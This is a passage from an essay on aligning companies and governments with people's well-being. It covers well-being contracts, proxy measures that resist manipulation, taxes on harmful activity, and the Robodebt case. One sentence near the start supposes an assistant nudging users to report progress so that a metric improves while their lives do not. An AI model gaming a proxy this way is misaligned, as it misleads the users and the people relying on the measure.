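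The company would also have a reason to seek a better assessment without improving anyone's life, for example by having the assistant encourage users to report progress. The proposal therefore depends on solving the problem of new proxies. Edelman and colleagues list as open questions how to measure things like social connection in a way that resists manipulation, and how to share the risk when benefits take years to appear. They report no trial of such a contract.

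The intermediary also needs bargaining power. Paying customers can threaten to take their money elsewhere, but users of a free social network can only threaten to leave, and their friends may stay behind. Edelman and colleagues suggest higher taxes on economic activity that harms people or has little to do with their well-being, which would also apply to free services. A government would have to agree on a measure of harm and pass the tax, probably against the opposition of the companies that would pay it.

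Markets help even less when the institution is a government. People who received Robodebt notices could not choose another benefits agency. A system like the Habermas Machine could have produced a summary of their objections within hours, but that would have helped them only if officials had been obliged to act on it.
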